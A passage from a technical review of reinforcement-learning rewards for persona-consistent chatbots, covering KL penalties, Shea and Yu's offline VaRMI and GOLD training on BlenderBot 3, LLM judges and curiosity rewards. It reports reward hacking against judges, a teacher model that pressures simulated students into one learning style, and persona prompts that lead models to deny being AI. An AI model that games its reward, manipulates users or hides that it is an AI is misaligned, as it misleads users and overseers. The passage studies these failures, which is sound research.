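The 2019 paper by Jaques and colleagues cites the 2016 self-play chatbot as an early attempt that relied on hand-crafted rewards, so a chain of citations connects those rewards to RLHF.

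None of these citation chains includes the persona systems. Neither Ziegler and colleagues nor Bai and colleagues cite a paper on persona rewards. Ziegler and colleagues published in September 2019, before RCDG, P² Bot and the later systems, but Bai and colleagues could have cited all of them. The two papers on users' reactions don't cite any persona-reward work either, although the second appeared months after P² Bot. The closest link is that Ziegler and colleagues cite a 2019 summarization paper co-written by Mesgar and Gurevych, who later built the four-reward persona system. Informal influence is still possible, but these papers offer no evidence of it.

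### Keeping, refreshing or dropping the penalty

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that RLHF still typically includes the penalty, because a model that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The reward usually arrives at the end of the reply, while the penalty is spread over the tokens, as in the puppy example.

Many researchers who train models to reason have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used training method, has no KL term. *UloRL* (2025) explicitly omits it too, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as its default. DAPO limits how much each update can gain by changing a token's probability, but it measures the change from a recent version of the model, so many small steps can still take the model a long way from where it began. The reward in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* checks whether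 the final answer matches the correct one, which is harder to exploit than a learned judgement of quality.

The evidence on whether dropping the penalty hurts performance is mixed. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a small Qwen model averaged 53.4% on maths tests when trained with the penalty and 54.0% without it. In *APO* (2025), a model that reads both images and text learned faster without the penalty and did better for most of the training, but its reasoning later declined, and it scored lower on general tests throughout. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a compromise. It keeps the penalty but updates the reference model at regular intervals, so the trained model can change a lot over time but not suddenly.

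When another language model judges the replies, the penalty may not help much. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a Llama model with rewards from such a judge and found severe reward hacking when a stronger judge checked the results. It then added the penalty at four weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and the hacking was similar at all four.

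## Learning from fixed, labelled replies: Shea and Yu on BlenderBot 3

The persona systems described so far let the chatbot write new replies and used a program to score them, so the chatbot could learn to write poor replies that still scored well. Shea and Yu instead trained their chatbot on a fixed set of replies written by people, each with a reward of +1 or −1 taken from existing labels. This is offline reinforcement learning, as in the work of Jaques and colleagues, but without a network that estimates future rewards.

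Shea and Yu started from the 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3, an open-source chatbot from Meta. Its supervised training had already included PersonaChat, and further supervised training only led to overfitting. Human judges had still found BlenderBot 3 less consistent than the first BlenderBot. Shea and Yu switched off its internet search and long-term memory, which often made mistakes, so that its replies depended only on the persona and the conversation.

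### Where the rewards came from

Many of the labelled pairs in Dialogue NLI consist of a PersonaChat utterance and a persona fact. For each of these pairs, Shea and Yu found the conversation the utterance came from and added the fact to the speaker's persona. They removed any existing fact that overlapped with the new one, to keep the two from clashing. An entailment label became a reward of +1 and a contradiction label a reward of −1. They dropped neutral pairs, which would have had a reward of zero. They also used an NLI classifier to filter out some doubtful labels, which left about 42,000 replies.

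In one example from the paper, the partner says that watching TV helps them forget a family they don't like. The reply wishes for a big family and adds, "i grew up in a very small town." It receives −1, presumably because the persona includes "i was born in london". In another example, the partner is about to do some "cheetah chasing" to stay in shape, and the reply is "you must be very fast. hunting is one of my favorite hobbies." It receives +1 because this persona likes to hunt. Both replies are fluent and fit the conversation, since a person wrote each one at that point in the dialogue.

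Shea and Yu trained only on such replies to rule out gibberish. A chatbot that samples its own replies can produce "hunting hunting hunting" and be rewarded for it, as happened to Mesgar and colleagues. This dataset contains no such reply, so training can never reward one, and Shea and Yu used no fluency score. However, punishing a reply could still make gibberish more likely, because it shifts probability to other replies and a reward of −1 doesn't determine which ones.

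Shea and Yu describe the rewards as human-annotated, but people annotated only the underlying facts, and rules turned those annotations into labels. When Welleck and colleagues had three people check each pair in their test set, at least two agreed with the label for 12,376 of 16,500 pairs, or 75%. Excluding contradictions made by swapping numbers, 82% of the entailments between an utterance and a persona fact passed this check, but only 66% of the contradictions did. Some statements labelled as contradictory can both be true, as in the London example, since someone born in London can easily grow up in a small town. The labels behind the penalties are therefore less reliable than those behind the rewards, although the extra filtering may have removed some errors.

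### Importance weights

REINFORCE averages over the replies that the chatbot would write now. A fixed dataset instead contains replies in the proportions in which people wrote them. Importance weights correct for the difference. For any quantity $f(y)$ that depends on the reply,

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, f(y) = \sum_y \pi_b(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_b(y)}\, f(y)$$

where $\pi$ is the chatbot's probability for the reply and $\pi_b$ is the probability that the human writers would produce it. If people give a reply 10% of the time and the chatbot would give it 2% of the time, the reply is five times too common in the data, so it gets a weight of 0.2.

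For a reply written word by word, the exact weight of each word is the product of the ratios for all words up to and including it, so small mismatches compound quickly. If every ratio were 1.5, the twentieth word would have a weight of about 3,300. Shea and Yu therefore use only each word's own ratio, which introduces some bias but makes training much more stable. The ratio's denominator is still a problem, because nobody knows how likely a crowdworker was to write a particular word.

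They tried two ways round this. The first is GOLD, which Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, developed for tasks such as summarization and translation. GOLD treats all recorded texts as equally likely, so the denominator is a constant and drops out. The weight of a word is then simply the chatbot's own probability for it:

$$w_t = \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training therefore concentrates on words that the model already expects and largely ignores surprising ones.

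The second is Shea and Yu's own method, VaRMI (Variance-Reducing MLE-Initialized importance sampling). The chatbot has already learned from human replies, so they assume the ratio for good replies is close to 1. VaRMI sets it to exactly 1 and keeps the GOLD weight for bad replies. Relative to their average, VaRMI's weights varied about half as much as GOLD's (1.91 against 3.81), as expected, because about half of them no longer vary.

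### One good reply and one bad reply

With either method, the update for a reply with reward $R$ is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_t w_t\, R\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The table applies it to two words from each example reply, with invented probabilities. As in the earlier REINFORCE example, the raw score of the recorded word changes by $w_t R\,(1-p)$ when $\alpha$ is 1.

| Word | Reward | Probability $p$ | GOLD weight | VaRMI weight | GOLD score change | VaRMI score change |
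|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hunting" | +1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | +0.09 | +0.90 |
| "hobbies" | +1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | +0.16 | +0.20 |
| "small" | −1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| "town" | −1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The word "hunting" connects the good reply to the persona, and VaRMI raises that word's score ten times as much as GOLD does. When the weight and reward are both 1, the update is the same as in supervised training, so VaRMI amounts to supervised training on the good replies plus a penalty on the bad ones.

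That penalty is close to unlikelihood training. Since $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi$, the update directly lowers each bad word's probability. The unlikelihood loss does the same with an extra factor of $1/(1-p)$, which is 1.1 for a word with probability 0.1 and 10 for one with probability 0.9. Shea and Yu object that unlikelihood training punishes single words, but their own formula does too, since it adds up a separate penalty for each word.

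The weight on bad replies matters because of a problem that Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) describe in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. In a fixed dataset, the same bad reply keeps coming up, however unlikely the model has become to write it. Without a weight, pushing that reply's probability closer to zero can always improve the training objective, and this eventually wrecks the model. With the weight, the penalty fades as the reply becomes unlikely. In their experiments with a Llama model on school maths problems, unweighted training helped at first but ended in mostly degenerate text. Those training examples came from the model itself, but the argument applies equally to human-written ones, so fluent data alone would not have kept BlenderBot fluent.

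Shea and Yu also set a small minimum weight to speed up training. Le Roux and colleagues prove that any minimum above zero on bad examples makes the penalty unlimited again. Shea and Yu trained for only four passes at a very low learning rate, so training may have ended before this did any damage.

Both weighting schemes have reappeared in work on large language models. Le Roux and colleagues weight good and bad answers asymmetrically, as VaRMI does, with a weight of 1 for good answers and a ratio of at most 1 for bad ones. They cite Pang and He but not Shea and Yu, so they probably arrived at this independently. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) multiply the ordinary supervised loss by the same word probability that GOLD uses. Training with this loss raised a small Qwen model's average on maths tests from 15.92 to 31.58, while ordinary supervised training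 raised it to 18.01. They cite GOLD but derive the weight without its assumption that all recorded texts are equally likely.

### The ranking test

Welleck and colleagues had built a test of 542 PersonaChat dialogues, each with 31 candidate replies: the real one, ten that entail the same fact, ten that contradict it and ten neutral ones. The table shows how often the model ranked each kind first. "Online RL" is Shea and Yu's version of RCDG.

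| Chatbot | Real reply | Entailing | Neutral | Contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 26.6% | 29.5% | 13.3% | 30.6% |
| + online RL | 27.5% | 30.4% | 10.9% | 31.2% |
| + GOLD | 37.5% | 37.3% | 5.4% | 19.9% |
| + VaRMI | 37.6% | 37.6% | 4.4% | 20.3% |

The original BlenderBot 3 was good at ranking the real reply first, but when it chose another reply, it picked a contradiction about as often as an entailing one. Both offline methods cut the share of top-ranked replies that contradict the persona by about a third, from 30.6% to 19.9% with GOLD and 20.3% with VaRMI. These improvements over BlenderBot 3 are statistically significant, but the differences between GOLD and VaRMI are not. About one in five top-ranked replies still contradicts the persona, even though the test labels come from the same rules as the rewards.

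This test can't detect a chatbot that talks about its persona too much. Every real reply in the test states a persona fact, so ranking a neutral reply first always counts as a mistake. In an actual conversation, a neutral reply, such as a question about the partner's day, is often best.

A second test did show a difference between the two methods. Shea and Yu held back 5,000 of their labelled replies and tracked the probability the chatbot assigned to them during training. VaRMI made the good replies more probable and the bad ones much less probable, nearly doubling the loss on the bad ones. GOLD made both kinds less probable, the bad ones more so. Pang and He had seen something similar when training a model to write questions. GOLD improved the model's questions, raising its BLEU score from 14.23 to 16.10, but the model gave a very low probability to many human-written questions, and its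 perplexity on them rose from 29 to 158.

### Confessing to pizza

Shea and Yu then recruited 90 people, mostly college students, and assigned 30 to each of three chatbots. Each person chatted for at least seven turns, then saw the chatbot's persona and rated the conversation's quality and how well the chatbot had represented that persona, both from 1 to 5.

| Chatbot | Quality | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
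| BlenderBot 3 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| + GOLD | 2.77 | 4.30 |
| + VaRMI | 3.33 | 3.97 |

GOLD's chatbot was rated the most consistent but had the lowest conversation quality. VaRMI raised both ratings a little. In the raw ratings, only GOLD's gain in consistency is statistically significant. Correcting for strict and lenient raters makes both of VaRMI's gains significant and shrinks the reported spread of the ratings from about 1 point to less than 0.3. With 30 people per chatbot, VaRMI's quality gain of 0.13 is weak evidence that people preferred it to the original chatbot.

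GOLD's drop of 0.43 in quality could also be due to chance, but the written comments are evidence that it was real. Several people said that the GOLD chatbot ignored what they had just told it and talked about its persona instead, and some found the conversation almost scripted. This is the egocentrism that Xu and colleagues complained of. The original BlenderBot was the only chatbot that drew several complaints about not representing its persona. In one conversation it claimed to be a musician, said it wasn't very good at its instruments, and then said it had never learned to play because its parents were police officers.

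A conversation with the GOLD chatbot shows the opposite fault. Its persona is a devoutly Catholic nurse at a children's hospital who likes purple, pizza and the TV series One Tree Hill. It states all five facts in its first three replies after the greeting, and six of its nine turns mention pizza. When the partner asks how often it goes to confession, it answers, "Every time i eat pizza." The partner asks whether it is confessing guilt about pizza, and it says it loves pizza too much to feel any. The partner then asks what it does confess, and it replies, "That i love pizza so much." When the partner objects that this isn't how confession works, the chatbot apologizes and asks whether the partner likes pizza.

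The sentences are readable English, and most of them agree with the persona. Human-written data had prevented broken language like "hunting hunting hunting", but the chatbot still returned to its persona even when this hurt the conversation. It couldn't have learned this by exploiting a classifier's mistakes, because no classifier scored its replies. Correct labels would have rewarded the same behaviour, since a reply that states a persona fact earns +1 whether or not it answers the question.

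The choice of data probably contributed, because with the neutral pairs gone, every rewarded reply stated a persona fact, and the chatbot got no further training on replies that simply react to the partner or ask a question. This affected VaRMI too. One VaRMI chatbot, whose persona loves ice cream, suggested eating it at a workout party. The partner told it to forget about ice cream and asked what colour to wear, and it answered, "What color is the ice cream?"

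GOLD's weighting may explain why its chatbot was worse. Pang and He warned that in open-ended dialogue, GOLD might concentrate on one common response, and suggested an extra reward for specific replies. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that the version of the weight that Wu and colleagues use has this effect. If people continue a sentence with "pizza" 60% of the time and "my job" 40%, and the model has learned these proportions, the weight favours "pizza", which makes it likelier still, so its weight rises again. If each round of training reaches its optimum before the weights change, "pizza" has a probability of about 99% after ten rounds. Ordinary supervised training, which VaRMI uses for good replies, would leave it at 60%.

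The proof covers training without negative rewards, and Shea and Yu's short training would not have come near the limit. It may still help explain why the GOLD chatbot kept returning to one subject even though its learning rate was half of VaRMI's.

Shea and Yu conclude that the highest consistency score may not be the best one, because few people would mention their whole persona in seven turns. VaRMI's 3.97 may be closer to the ideal than GOLD's 4.30. The ratings alone couldn't show this, because raters judged how well the chatbot represented its persona, and reciting the persona counted in its favor.

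### The comparison with RCDG

The online RL version in the ranking test was meant to represent Song and colleagues' approach. Its results did not differ significantly from BlenderBot 3's, and the share of contradictions ranked first rose slightly, from 30.6% to 31.2%. But this version differed from RCDG in ways that probably made it weaker.

Shea and Yu left out the naturalness reward. They explain that, according to Song and colleagues, leaving it out improves consistency but lowers quality, which their own automatic tests didn't measure. In the RCDG results, however, adding the naturalness reward improved consistency as well.

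They also replaced the Dialogue NLI classifier with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained on a general NLI dataset drawn from many kinds of text. This classifier may miss contradictions that count only under Dialogue NLI's looser definition. It might still do better than the image-caption classifier that did poorly on Dialogue NLI, but Shea and Yu don't report its accuracy on persona facts. The offline methods, in contrast, were trained on Dialogue NLI labels and then evaluated on a test built from the same kind of labels.

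Offline training therefore beat a simplified form of RCDG, but its performance against the full system is unknown. The human study did not include the online version, so it is also unknown whether that chatbot's language degraded without the naturalness reward.

The advantage in computation is clearer. Offline training took about 36 hours per model on two graphics cards, including the tests after each pass, and didn't require the chatbot to generate any replies. But the number of examples is fixed, whereas online training can keep producing new ones.

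### A reward for denying being a bot

Shea and Yu also warn that a persona encourages a chatbot to pretend to be human. If a user asks whether it is a bot, an honest yes will almost certainly contradict a persona with a job, parents and a favourite food, so a consistency reward would favour lying. Shea and Yu told all their participants in advance that they would be talking to a chatbot, and did not test how it answered this question.

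Recent studies show that a persona can have this effect even without a reward, when it is only part of the instructions. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) asked 16 open-weight models about their knowledge and expertise. The models acknowledged being AI in more than 99% of replies under neutral instructions, but in only 36.2% when told to act as a professional such as a neurosurgeon.

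*RealityTest* (2026) used questions that people had written to find out whether they were talking to a machine. When asked directly while playing a role, 17 text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model. The instruction "Never say you are AI" cut the rate to between 3% and 27%, even for the models that had disclosed this most often. The EU's AI Act and a California law now require AI systems to disclose that they are AI.

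Neither study trained a model with a persona reward, so they don't show how much one would add to the problem. In the study of professional personas, adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the instructions raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6% while leaving the role in place.

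## Persona rewards with large language models, 2025 and 2026

Shea and Yu took their rewards from existing labels on pairs of short sentences. By 2025, researchers could instead ask a large language model whether a reply fitted a persona, even when the persona was a biography of several hundred words. The purpose of the training had also changed. Much of the newer work trains models to imitate people, so that other AI systems can practise on simulated students, patients or customers. Games are another use. *CustomerSim* (2026), a paper on simulated shoppers, notes that its work differs from most reinforcement learning for persona adherence, which concerns fictional characters.

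### A language model as the judge

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to play three roles: a person getting to know a stranger, a student with a particular learning style, and a therapy patient. Without this training, such models drift out of character. For example, a simulated patient with depression may become cheerful after a few turns.

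A larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, acts as the judge. Its verdict $J(x, y)$ is 1 if line $y$ is consistent with text $x$ and 0 if not. Abdulhai and colleagues define three scores. Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of a speaker's $T$ lines that fit the persona $P$:

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

Line-to-line consistency compares each line with everything the speaker said earlier:

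$$C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\,\min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

Because the score is a minimum, a single conflict gives a line a score of 0. Nie and colleagues had built a detector for this kind of self-contradiction, which the rewards based on persona facts all missed. For the third score, question-and-answer consistency, the judge writes five multiple-choice questions about the persona. The speaking model answers them at each point in the conversation, and the score is the share it gets right.

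The scores can differ because a dialogue can be consistent from line to line and still contradict the persona. One persona, Ethan, grew up in Wisconsin and works for a brewery there, but when a model plays him, he says he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works in search and rescue. He then tells a rescue story that fits these false claims, so only a comparison with the persona reveals the error. Abdulhai and colleagues think this is why line-to-line consistency rose in longer conversations with two of their models while prompt-to-line consistency fell.

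They used only prompt-to-line consistency as the reward, dropping the separate rewards for fluency and relevance. They first gave the model supervised training on dialogues generated by three small language models, then trained it with PPO, rewarding each of its lines according to the judge's verdict. A fixed model played the other speaker, much as in P² Bot.

### What the reward added

The table gives prompt-to-line consistency in 40 new conversations with 10 personas. Like Shea and Yu's method, KTO is offline and learns from recorded lines labelled good or bad.

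| Training | Open chat | Student | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.619 | 0.824 | 0.657 |
| Supervised | 0.980 | 0.826 | 0.561 |
| Supervised, then KTO | 0.968 | 0.585 | 0.339 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 0.981 | 0.994 | 0.904 |

By these figures, the share of inconsistent lines fell from 38% to 2% in open chat and from 34% to 10% for the patient, which are larger reductions than the "more than 55%" claimed in the abstract. But supervised training produced nearly all of the improvement in open chat, the task closest to PersonaChat. Mistral, one of the models that supplied the training dialogues, already scored 0.955 on that task, so the Llama model may have just learned to imitate a more consistent model.

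The reward made a clear difference for the student and the patient. As conversations grew from 10 lines to 60, the trained patient's score fell from 0.953 to 0.877, while the untrained model's fell from 0.738 to 0.571.

Larger models need less help with biographical facts. Without any persona training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.974 in open chat and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.989. When playing patients, they scored only 0.639 and 0.459. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that RLHF gives models a cheerful, helpful manner that conflicts with playing someone depressed or disagreeable. More recent models do well on a broader test, *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), which checks whether a persona governs what a model does in surveys, chats, websites and desktop software. The best of 20 model set-ups passed up to 84.7% of the time.

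### What the judge lets through

The same judge supplied the reward and produced the scores in the table, so its reliability affects both the training and the reported results. According to the paper's tables, the judge agreed with human raters 80% of the time on average, and the raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. The paper's text puts these figures at 77% and 69%. In both cases, the judge agreed with the raters about as often as they agreed with one another.

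The people saw the conversation, however, while the judge for prompt-to-line consistency is given only one line and the persona. RCDG's reward had the same gap. A line that fits the persona earns full marks even if it doesn't address the question or repeats an earlier line. In the paper's example of a perfect score, a social work student called Anaís talks about food and bringing people together in all five of her turns, and she begins two of them by thanking her partner for the interest in her story.

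Other printed verdicts are wrong. When the false Ethan describes more than five years with his rescue organization, the judge accepts the line because it shows a passion for the environment. P² Bot's Receiver seemed likely to make the same error, accepting a false statement because it is on the right topic.

In another sample, the student is supposed to connect ideas from different subjects, and does so in every line. The judge's explanations all describe the lines as fitting the persona, but three end in "YES", which is the answer for a line that *contradicts* it. The conversation therefore scores 0.4 instead of 1. Errors like this may account for some of the untrained student's measured inconsistency, and some of the improvement may have come from learning to write lines that the judge labels correctly.

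Abdulhai and colleagues report that the trained model did about as well as the original on AlpacaEval 2, a general test of following instructions (22.5% against 22.9%). This is weak evidence that its conversation did not get worse. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some models deliberately trained to exploit a biased judge lost very little on a similar general test.

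In a more relevant check, GPT-4o mini rated 10 conversations per role. The trained patient got 50% for coherence, 40% for adaptivity and 35% for informativeness, but there are no ratings of the untrained patient for comparison. The paper also reports that human raters confirmed the gains in consistency, but it gives no figures.

GPT-4o mini also rated how varied the trained models' strategies were, at 68% in open chat, 70% for the student and 50% for the patient. It again did not rate the untrained models, so it is unknown whether training reduced variety. There was reason to worry that it would, because a model can raise its score by writing duller dialogue, as was also true for RCDG. Abdulhai and colleagues observed that the untrained Llama model wrote much more varied dialogue than Mistral and was less consistent. They also acknowledge that their reward may penalize justified changes.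 For example, it favours a patient who always matches the original description over one who realistically gets better during therapy.

### A reward for learning about the user

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, took up the other idea, rewarding a chatbot for finding out about its partner. Their chatbot plays a teacher, and a small Gemma model plays a student who prefers either stories or hands-on activities. The teacher isn't told which. After each exchange, a larger Gemma model, which stays fixed during training, estimates the probability $p_t(u^*)$ of the student's true type $u^*$.

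They tried several ways of turning that probability into a reward. The accuracy reward pays for how far the estimate is above a random guess:

$$r_{\text{acc}} = p_{t+1}(u^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The differential version pays only for improvement:

$$r_{\text{diff}} = p_{t+1}(u^*) - p_t(u^*)$$

Suppose the probability starts at 0.5 and the teacher learns nothing new after the second exchange.

| | Exchange 1 | Exchange 2 | Exchange 3 | Exchange 4 | Total |
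|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of true type | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | |
| Accuracy reward | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Differential reward | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The accuracy reward adds another 0.4 for every further exchange, whereas the differential reward adds nothing, so asking the same question again does not increase the total. A third version rewards the gain in $\log p$ instead of the gain in $p$.

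DiscoveryScore worked on much the same principle in 2018, but Wan and colleagues don't cite it or any of the persona systems. They trace their idea to curiosity rewards for agents that explore unfamiliar environments. Abdulhai and colleagues cite Shea and Yu, whose reliance on labelled data they wanted to avoid. Jaques, who led the 2019 study of users' reactions, is the last author of both 2025 papers.

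The curiosity reward is multiplied by 9 and added to a score for conversation quality. Wan and colleagues cite a theorem that rewards for improvement leave the best policy unchanged and only make it easier to find. The theorem doesn't quite cover their formula, because the differential rewards over a complete conversation add up to the final probability minus the first one. A teacher who identifies the student therefore earns more in total. This is probably helpful, since the quality score ignores the student's type and so gives the teacher no reason to adapt.

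### Longer lessons and persuaded students

The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro compared each teacher's conversations with those of a teacher trained only on the quality score. The table shows how often it preferred the teacher with the curiosity reward.

| Curiosity reward | Adapts better, story students | Adapts better, hands-on students | Better quality, all students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.5% | 59.5% | 40.5% |
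| Gain in accuracy | 94% | 56.5% | 40.25% |
| Gain in log accuracy | 94.5% | 53.5% | 57.5% |
| Low entropy | 0.5% | 96% | 64.75% |

Three of the four rewards made the teacher adapt better to both kinds of student, but only the gain in log accuracy did so without lowering the quality ratings. As expected from the arithmetic, the teacher learned to prolong the conversation when it was rewarded for accuracy at every turn, but not when it was rewarded only for improvement.

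The last row shows a worse failure. The entropy reward favors certainty in the classifier's judgment of the student, whether or not that judgment is right. A teacher can therefore earn it by making every student look like the same type. In one printed conversation, the student says they love stories and games. The teacher replies, "I actually prefer hands-on learning too", as if the student had said so, and proposes experiments. The student immediately agrees that they learn best by doing things.

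Averaged over both types, this teacher wins 48.25% of the comparisons on adaptation, which looks like no effect. Its quality rating is the highest of the four. The instructions for the quality comparison don't mention learning styles, so a teacher that overrides the student's preference can still appear to give an excellent lesson.

Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and attribute it partly to the quality score. They address it by rewarding belief in the student's true type, which is possible because simulated students come with labels. But the student was also far too easy to persuade. Abdulhai and colleagues cite this problem as a reason for training students to stick to their learning style. The negotiation chatbots of 2017 had similarly exploited a fixed partner.

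No person talked to any of these teachers, and the task included only two types of student. A second task, recommending exercise to users with 20 attributes, has results only for a scripted questioner. The evaluation also didn't measure whether students learned anything. The sample lesson on circulation is mostly about a superhero and contains almost no facts about the heart.

Newer work penalizes conversation length directly. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) rewards a model for each piece of information a question draws out, up to a limit, and subtracts from the reward when a question makes no progress. P² Bot, which sometimes asked redundant questions, had no such penalty.

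### Sounding like a particular person

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict what someone would say next in an everyday conversation, without assigning personas. Another copy of the same model set the reward by scoring each predicted reply for similarity in meaning to the real one and for including all of the real reply's information.

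The judge's score rose to about 1.8 out of 2 when the model reasoned before replying. But when human annotators compared 100 of the model's replies with the real ones, they never preferred the model's. They preferred the original model's replies over the real ones 36.5% of the time, and those of a model with ordinary supervised training 47.25% of the time.

The trained model had learned to write very long replies, repeat recent lines word for word, ask needless questions, and offer several alternative replies in parentheses. Each of these raises the chance that some part of the text matches what the person said. Gandhi and colleagues added filters and a reward for appropriate length, but other reward hacks appeared.

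Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, had more success. Their 8-billion-parameter Qwen model imitates a specific person, using that person's earlier messages and a persona that another model has summarized from them. The judge is a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. It sees the earlier messages, the real reply and the generated one, and rates from 1 to 7 which of the two the person wrote. A 7 means that the generated reply seems much more likely to be real. The reward is

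$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

where $s$ is the rating. A 4 earns 0.5, while a 5, 6 or 7 all earn 0.67. Wang and colleagues introduced this cap because, in early runs, the judge came to find the model's replies more human than those of actual humans, which they regarded as reward hacking. They also penalized replies that were much longer or shorter than the real one, and included a small KL penalty.

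This closely resembles RCDG's naturalness reward, except that RCDG's classifier was continually updated on the chatbot's latest output. The new judge is very large and fixed, so any weakness the model learns to exploit will remain.

In a test with 360 people, each participant read someone's earlier messages and picked which of two replies that person had written. The table shows how often they picked the model's reply. The similarity reward is adapted from *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which uses a judge to compare features such as stance and emotion with those of the real reply.

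| Training | Conversations with AI assistants | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 49% | 41% |
| + similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| + reward for passing as the person | 57% | 50% |

The gain over supervised training held with people as well as with the judge, on both datasets. The 57% is a little odd because, even with its 5-point margin of error, it means participants mistook the model for the real person more often than they correctly identified the real person. The cap did not entirely prevent this, perhaps because a rating of 5 already favours the generated reply and still earns more reward than a 4. The model may have learned what people *expect* a human message to look like.

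It is less clear that the model learned to keep to a persona. Removing either the persona or the earlier messages hardly changed how human the replies seemed to an automatic judge. Wang and colleagues measured whether replies suited the user's known behaviour, but not how often replies contradicted it, and they report no measure of variety. Other role-play training still combines several reward terms. *Character-R1* (2026), for example, uses automatically checkable rewards and reports its largest gains in knowledge, persona and memory.

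### Does a stronger judge close the shortcuts?

There is some evidence that a stronger judge helps. Gandhi and colleagues tried their model's tricks on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge, and all of them worked less well. Wang and colleagues trained against a far larger judge than Gandhi and colleagues had, and people preferred the results. But the two experiments differ in the question put to the judge, the data, the trained model and the cap, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the judge's size.

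The test was also an easy one for Claude, because the model had learned its tricks against a small Qwen judge. Training against Claude would have favoured tricks that work on Claude, but Gandhi and colleagues couldn't afford to try it. The 397-billion-parameter judge did need a cap to stop hacking. Severe hacking also occurred in an earlier experiment that trained a Llama model against reasoning judges.

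In the study with deliberately biased judges, models learned to exploit preferences for certain words and for self-praise on both datasets, but exploited preferences for a certain tone and for format on only one dataset each. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* suggests that the behaviour was too rare in the other cases for the model to discover in the time available. A judge that seems safe in a short run may therefore still be exploited if training continues.

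This kind of bias can easily arise when a judge scores role-play. *TRACE Bench* (2026) warns that the judge can merge fluency, length, theatricality and fidelity to the persona into a single impression. A model could then raise its persona score just by being more theatrical.

A judge's verdicts also depend on what it is given to read. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator without access to the user's profile preferred the reply written without that profile in 62.5% of comparisons. When the evaluator was given the profile, that fell to 54.8%, although the replies were the same. Abdulhai and colleagues' judge reads each line without the rest of the conversation, so even a more capable judge could not detect that Anaís has said the same thing before. Wan and colleagues made the clearest fix in any of these papers by keeping their classifier but rewarding improvement instead of accuracy, after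 which the teacher stopped dragging out its lessons.

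## How the persona cases compare with reward hacking in chatbot RLHF

Each of the six persona systems from 2019 to 2023 has at least one recorded failure. The table lists these failures along with each system's rewards, main safeguards, and the source of its judge, which is the program or data used to rate replies. "Four rewards" refers to the system of Mesgar and colleagues, "guessed profiles" to that of Lu and colleagues, and "offline labels" to that of Shea and Yu.

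| System | Rewarded for | Source of the judge | Safeguard | Observed failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCDG | Consistency with the persona, sounding human | NLI classifier; classifier retrained against the chatbot | Naturalness reward, updates on human replies | Less varied text with the consistency reward alone |
| P² Bot | Revealing both personas, coherence, style | Receiver trained on PersonaChat; the chatbot's own classifier; GPT | Short training in small steps | Loops in self-play, redundant questions |
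| Four rewards | Consistency, topic, fluency, little repetition | NLI classifier; BERT; GPT; a formula | Balanced weights | Repeated persona words with the consistency reward alone |
| Guessed profiles | Match between guessed profile and reply | Classifier trained on PersonaChat | Low learning rate, early stopping | Damaged replies when the reward was scaled up |
| COSPLAY | Covering both personas, common ground, fluency | Word graph; coherence classifier; language model | Coherence score, early stopping | Rambling about itself, later constant questions |
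| Offline labels | Stating a persona fact without contradicting one | Dialogue NLI labels | Human-written replies only | Reciting the persona (GOLD version) |

RCDG and the four-reward system failed this way only when researchers removed part of the reward to test its effect, whereas P² Bot's redundant questions and the GOLD chatbot's recitation occurred in the finished systems.

RLHF replaces a hand-written reward formula with a reward model fitted to people's choices. It has still produced failures similar to those caused by badly chosen formulas.

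### The score keeps rising after quality has peaked

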